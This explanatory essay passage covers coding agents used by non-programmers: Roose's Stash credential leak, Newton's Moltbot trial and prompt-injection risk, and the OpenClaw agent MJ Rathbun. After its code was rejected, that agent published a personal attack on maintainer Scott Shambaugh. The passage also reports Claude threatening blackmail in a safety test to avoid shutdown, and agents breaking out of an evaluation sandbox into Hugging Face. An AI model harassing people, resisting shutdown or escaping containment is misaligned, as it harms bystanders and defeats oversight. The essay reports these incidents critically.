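Results on everyday research work are more mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often coding agents finished its own researchers' tasks without help. EconoTimes reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. It also reports a rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

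Better models may not explain the whole improvement, since researchers may also have learned to hand over more suitable tasks. Agents were still failing or needing help on more than half of these jobs, even though the company's staff know how to use them. Some staff complained of "AI slop".

A study of more than 700 software firms found that coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers wrote but not the amount of software the firms shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Marcus had also written that big projects would need expert software architects for at least another decade or two. The Bun port is consistent with this, because Sumner is such an expert, but it also shows that AI directed by an expert can complete the last 20% of a very large job. For someone without that expertise, finishing the first 80% quickly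 is still little evidence that they can finish the rest.

Marcus's objection about debugging has held up best for people like Roose. He asked what a non-coder would do if LunchBox Buddy misread the photo or suggested a recipe that needed more of an ingredient than the fridge contained. Such mistakes hardly matter for lunch, but he thought that mistakes by an automatic email writer could do serious harm.

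Roose's partial answer was that Bolt debugged its own code, and agents have become much better at that. Sumner rarely fixed faults by hand and instead changed the instructions that had produced them. But he knew what to look for. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began undoing one another's work, and he had to tell them which commands to avoid. Willison called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

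Sumner also had tests that engineers had written for the old version, which together made more than a million individual checks. For each piece of new code, at least two other copies of Claude looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first copy's reasoning.

Some faults got through anyway. In one case, Claude replaced a Zig check with a Rust check that looked almost identical. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the released version, and this one contained an instruction the program needed. The developers' test version worked, so an amateur trying it out would have seen nothing wrong, but the released version could fail when a programmer edited a web page and expected it to refresh.

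A programmer who commented on Marcus's post gave a more ordinary example. A program that calculates profit margins might count all charges when it should count only some. It could pass every test, and everyone would believe the figure until somebody added up a couple of hundred invoices by hand.

An amateur can use part of Sumner's method by asking a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's work. The tests are harder to copy because someone has to decide what the right result would be, though that doesn't always take programming knowledge. Roose could have required LunchBox Buddy never to suggest a food that wasn't in the photo, then tried it on a dozen fridges. But he couldn't have written a test for a security hole he had never heard of.

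More people are now in his position. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI originally designed Codex for software developers, but use grew fastest among people outside that group.

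## Claude Code, Moltbot and the risks of giving agents access

Over the 2025 holiday break, Roose and Newton both built things with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It runs in a terminal on the user's computer, where it can write files, start programs and, with permission, use the browser. They presented the results on January 9, 2026, in the Hard Fork episode *Grok’s Undressing Scandal + Claude Code Capers + Casey Busts a Reddit Hoax* (2026).

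### Two websites and a reading app

Newton wanted to replace a one-page Squarespace site that cost him almost $200 a year. He told Claude Code in plain English that he wanted something bold and a little dramatic, with hints of pixel art. He had a working prototype within a couple of minutes, he wrote in Platformer. Over the next hour he added an animated loading screen, a newsletter sign-up box, a feed of his Bluesky posts and sections that fetch his latest articles and podcast episodes. Then he put the site online for free and canceled Squarespace.

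The hour doesn't include the setup. Newton's boyfriend, who works at Anthropic, had already installed Claude Code for him, and Newton had most of the accounts and permissions the tool needed from an earlier half-hour project, a phone app. A novice without that help would have taken longer. A week later, in Platformer's *Claude Code for writers*, Newton added that Claude "regularly made strange choices and outright errors" that he had to correct, and that he didn't understand the code at all. He presumably caught those errors because he could see them on the page.

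According to The Applied AI Observer's *Journalists Learn to Vibe Code* (2026), Roose rebuilt his own website in 20 minutes and included a hidden command that turns it into a garish 1990s homepage. He spent about two hours on Stash, his replacement for Pocket, a read-it-later app that Mozilla discontinued. Stash had a browser extension, a phone app, a way to import Kindle highlights and a feature that read articles aloud. Roose had asked for the read-aloud feature on the morning of the recording, and it worked five minutes later.

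Stash is better evidence than LunchBox Buddy, which suggested a turkey sandwich that would have suited almost any fridge. Roose was using Stash himself, and it was easy to check whether a saved article appeared on the phone. Stash did copy an existing product, which was one of Gary Marcus's complaints about the 2025 apps, but Pocket's former users had a good reason to want a copy.

### The comparison with ChatGPT

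The hosts returned to the subject a week later, in an episode transcribed as StationLM's *Jonathan Haidt Strikes Again + What You Vibecoded + An Update on the Forkiverse* (2026). Newton had texted Roose to ask whether it was crazy to call Claude Code the most important thing in AI since ChatGPT, and Roose didn't think it was.

Newton argued that ordinary people were learning they could build something useful without really knowing what they were doing. Six months earlier, he said, the results would have been bad or would have taken a lot of technical knowledge. In Platformer he credited the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November. He compared it to the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people learned at about the same time that they could ask a computer a question and get a pretty good answer. The hosts also compared the strain on Anthropic's servers to OpenAI's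 struggle to keep ChatGPT running in its early weeks.

They based the comparison on their own projects, social media posts and messages from listeners, and had no user numbers to support it. The fivefold growth in Codex users over the next six months suggests that they had spotted a real change. Newton also repeated the disclosure about his boyfriend and told listeners that they could probably do much the same with Codex, which suggests that he was not trying to promote Claude.

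One of those listeners was Joe, a welder with a high school education and no programming experience. Over a few months he connected Claude to his business records and 3D modeling program. He used it to track jobs, prepare estimates, organize contracts and write programs for computer-controlled cutting machines. He also built agents that searched for work in his area. Another listener, Faye Bell, sells wallpaper to interior designers. She made a calculator that works out how much paper a wall needs and draws the layout, which she used to do by hand in Photoshop or InDesign.

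The hosts had asked for projects and read out their favorites, so people whose apps failed had little chance of being heard. Both examples go beyond Roose's "software for one" because errors in the software affect other people. A designer who trusts a faulty calculator ends up a roll of wallpaper short. However, Joe and Bell have an advantage over Roose because they can check the output without reading code. A welder can tell when an estimate looks too low, and a wallpaper seller can measure a wall.

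### How Stash exposed Roose's credentials

After the January 9 episode, so many people asked for Stash that Roose decided to release it. He had Claude Code prepare a public version and a landing page, then put the code on GitHub. When someone on X asked whether the app could handle a backlog of bookmarked posts, Roose replied that he had no idea what it would do. Newton was delighted that a software developer would be so honest.

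Then Roose discovered that the public version revealed his credentials for several of the sites he used. He called it his first AI security breach and asked Claude to scrub his personal information from the code.

An app that fetches things from a person's accounts needs a way to log in. Keeping the login details in code on that person's own computer is careless but may never cause trouble. Publishing the code exposes those details to strangers. The app still works afterward, so neither Roose nor an agent that only looks for error messages would get any warning. In February 2025 he had worried that AI might slip malicious code past him, but this leak did not require malicious intent.

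Removing the credentials from the code fixed only part of the problem, because GitHub normally keeps earlier versions of a project and someone may already have copied it. The safe course is to cancel the exposed credentials and create new ones. Roose didn't mention on air doing this, or report that anyone had misused the old ones.

A professional might have made the same mistake, but would probably have known to look for it. Before publishing, Roose could have asked Claude to check the code for passwords and keys. This takes no programming skill, but he would have had to know about the danger. His new users were sending him feature requests within minutes. Newton suggested telling them to copy the code and make their own version, which would have passed the same problem on to more people who couldn't read the code.

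### Newton's trial of Moltbot

Two weeks after Stash accidentally leaked a few logins, Newton deliberately gave Moltbot access to his email and calendar. Moltbot was a free, open-source personal agent by the developer Peter Steinberger, who had originally wanted to use Claude Code through WhatsApp. It was first called Clawdbot, though it had no connection to Anthropic, and was soon renamed again, to OpenClaw. In Hard Fork's January 30 episode, *Tech Grapples With ICE + Casey Tries Clawdbot, a Risky New A.I. Assistant* (2026), Roose described its sudden popularity among San Francisco tech workers and said he was glad Newton had tried it so that he didn't have to.

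Newton found Moltbot a lot like Claude Code, but with a better memory. Claude Code often lost track of the previous day's work, which constantly frustrated him. Moltbot wrote notes to a text file and kept rereading them, so when he wanted to change a tool from the day before, Moltbot could find it.

As a precaution, he disabled Moltbot's connection to Telegram, a messaging app through which it could receive orders, because anyone who broke into his Telegram account might have been able to control his computer. He also connected only services that were not "life or death" for him, and used the agent mainly to prepare a morning briefing rather than to run errands on the web.

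Email is an odd thing to put in that category, because many companies send password resets by email and anyone who knows the address can put text in front of an agent that reads the inbox. Newton told listeners that prompt injection was very hard to prevent, and that such a tool should be used in a sandbox, without access to anything like a bank account, but he admitted that his own way of using it was "undeniably risky".

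Some enthusiasts were buying Mac Minis, small desktop computers, to run Moltbot on a separate machine. This protects the files on the owner's main computer. It gives much less protection to an inbox or a calendar, because an agent with the login can reach those from any machine.

Newton wanted to type "good morning" and get the weather, important emails, the day's appointments and overdue tasks. He then added professional wrestling broadcasts, new episodes of *RuPaul's Drag Race*, and the week's film releases, with the stars and a one-sentence synopsis of each. After a few days he had something that worked "about 70% of the time".

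During the recording he typed the greeting, but no briefing appeared. He thought this might be because he had already run it several times that morning while preparing for the show. He said he didn't know what had gone wrong inside it and never would.

If the briefing has a 70 percent chance of working each morning, and each morning is independent, the chance of five good mornings in a row is about 17 percent (0.7 to the fifth power). For an even chance of a perfect working week, it would have to work about 87 percent of the time. Newton's figure was a rough impression, and failures may well have come in clusters, for example if one connection stayed broken for two days. Clustering would make a perfect week more likely, but also lead to longer stretches with no briefing.

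An incomplete briefing that looks finished would be worse than a missing one, because Newton might skip his inbox and miss an email that needed an answer. If the briefing were missing, he would notice and could open his calendar instead. He didn't separate the two kinds of failure in his estimate.

Roose told listeners not to install Moltbot unless they knew what they were doing and were willing to take some risks. He wasn't going to install it himself. Newton agreed that it was unsafe for many uses. He was almost as bothered by how little new it let him do, and said that after hours of connecting services he had a very complicated widget that told him the weather.

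Newton still thought Moltbot was worth watching. People had always needed a separate program for each kind of task, and he saw in Moltbot a sign that one agent might take over many of them. He said that in his experience covering AI, "stuff that barely works in January might be pretty fricking good by November". By that November, large companies were offering personal agents to the public, but the best model on ShellBench still failed nearly four tasks in ten. His forecast was therefore more accurate about the availability of these products than about their reliability.

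The craze made Roose worry that cautious people would fall far behind the enthusiasts. He had been advising schools and nonprofits that were still debating whether staff could use AI to take notes in meetings. Newton replied that nobody had to be talked into getting an email account or a smartphone. He expected people to adopt agents if they became useful enough and to resist them if they mostly threatened jobs. Roose's own advice about Moltbot supports Newton. Someone who ignored Moltbot in January and waited for a safer product lost very little.

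### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Newton's experiment mainly put Newton himself at risk. Three weeks later, the hosts interviewed Scott Shambaugh in Hard Fork's February 20 episode, *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me + Hot Mess Express* (2026). An agent had attacked Shambaugh even though he had never installed one of these systems or agreed to take part in any experiment.

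Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. He had found a small way to make it faster and left the job for a newcomer. Writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have, but it gave a beginner a way into the project. An OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted the change instead. The maintainers had been receiving so many low-quality AI contributions that they required a human to submit any AI-assisted code and show that they understood it. Shambaugh rejected the agent's submission.

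A couple of hours later, the agent posted a comment that tagged Shambaugh and linked to an article of about 1,100 words on its blog. The article accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice against AI and guarding a "fiefdom" out of insecurity, and used personal information about him from the internet. Shambaugh said it read like a rant by a toddler with full command of English. He laughed at it but also thought it was serious, because the next target might get a text message with a bitcoin address and a threat to publish.

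Shambaugh's case reminded Roose of a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude had threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Shambaugh pointed out that researchers had contrived that scenario, whereas his case had happened in real life. It remained unclear how much a person had been involved in his case.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously shortly before the interview and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh published the account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his website, The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and usually answered its questions in five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterward without explaining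 why.

The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary this was. Getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks, but this file had only a few boastful lines in plain English. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had appeared. So even if nobody ordered the attack, it's unclear whether a person or the agent wrote the instruction that made it likely.

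Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote and published the article without direction or approval, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence was the agent's activity on GitHub. He reported in The Shamblog that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. The agent later apologized and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look much like trolling.

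The activity record is good evidence against a human doing all the work by hand. It is weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have typed an instruction in a few seconds and Shambaugh couldn't see the operator's private messages. His 75 percent figure is a careful guess by the person under attack. On the podcast he said both main possibilities were frightening: either an agent had chosen to go after a person who stood in its way, or someone now had a tool that made it easy to harass people at scale.

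The operator had followed some of Newton's advice about Moltbot. The agent ran in a sandbox, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's personal data. But it could still publish to the open internet, so the sandbox didn't protect Shambaugh.

Newton concluded that he wouldn't want his own autonomous agent loose on the internet, because he could imagine a court holding him liable for what it did. He also joked that setting one up on a personal computer would be crazy and that he didn't know anyone who would. Roose thought the law would eventually have to connect people to the agents they deploy, so that a human was always accountable.

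Shambaugh suggested giving agents something like license plates, which don't show a car owner's name but let the authorities find it after an accident. The comparison is imperfect because cars have to use public roads, where a missing plate is easy to see, while people can run open-source agents at home and post under any name. Shambaugh recognized this and wanted platforms such as GitHub to be required to enforce the rules. Monitoring by the AI companies would not have been enough in his case, since the operator had switched between models from several providers and no single company could see everything the agent did.

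Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about Shambaugh with quotations he had never written. Its reporter had used an AI tool that made them up. After Shambaugh complained, the site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized by name. Shambaugh had no comparable way to hold MJ Rathbun's operator to account.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The hosts' fears looked more realistic by the end of the year. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without the malicious user Roose had imagined in January 2025. Roose and Newton discussed misbehaving agents in the first episode of *Machine Gods* that fall.

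The break-in weakens the hosts' best practical advice, which was to keep an agent in a sandbox. OpenAI was supposed to contain these agents, and it knows far more about sandboxing than someone installing Moltbot on a spare Mac Mini.
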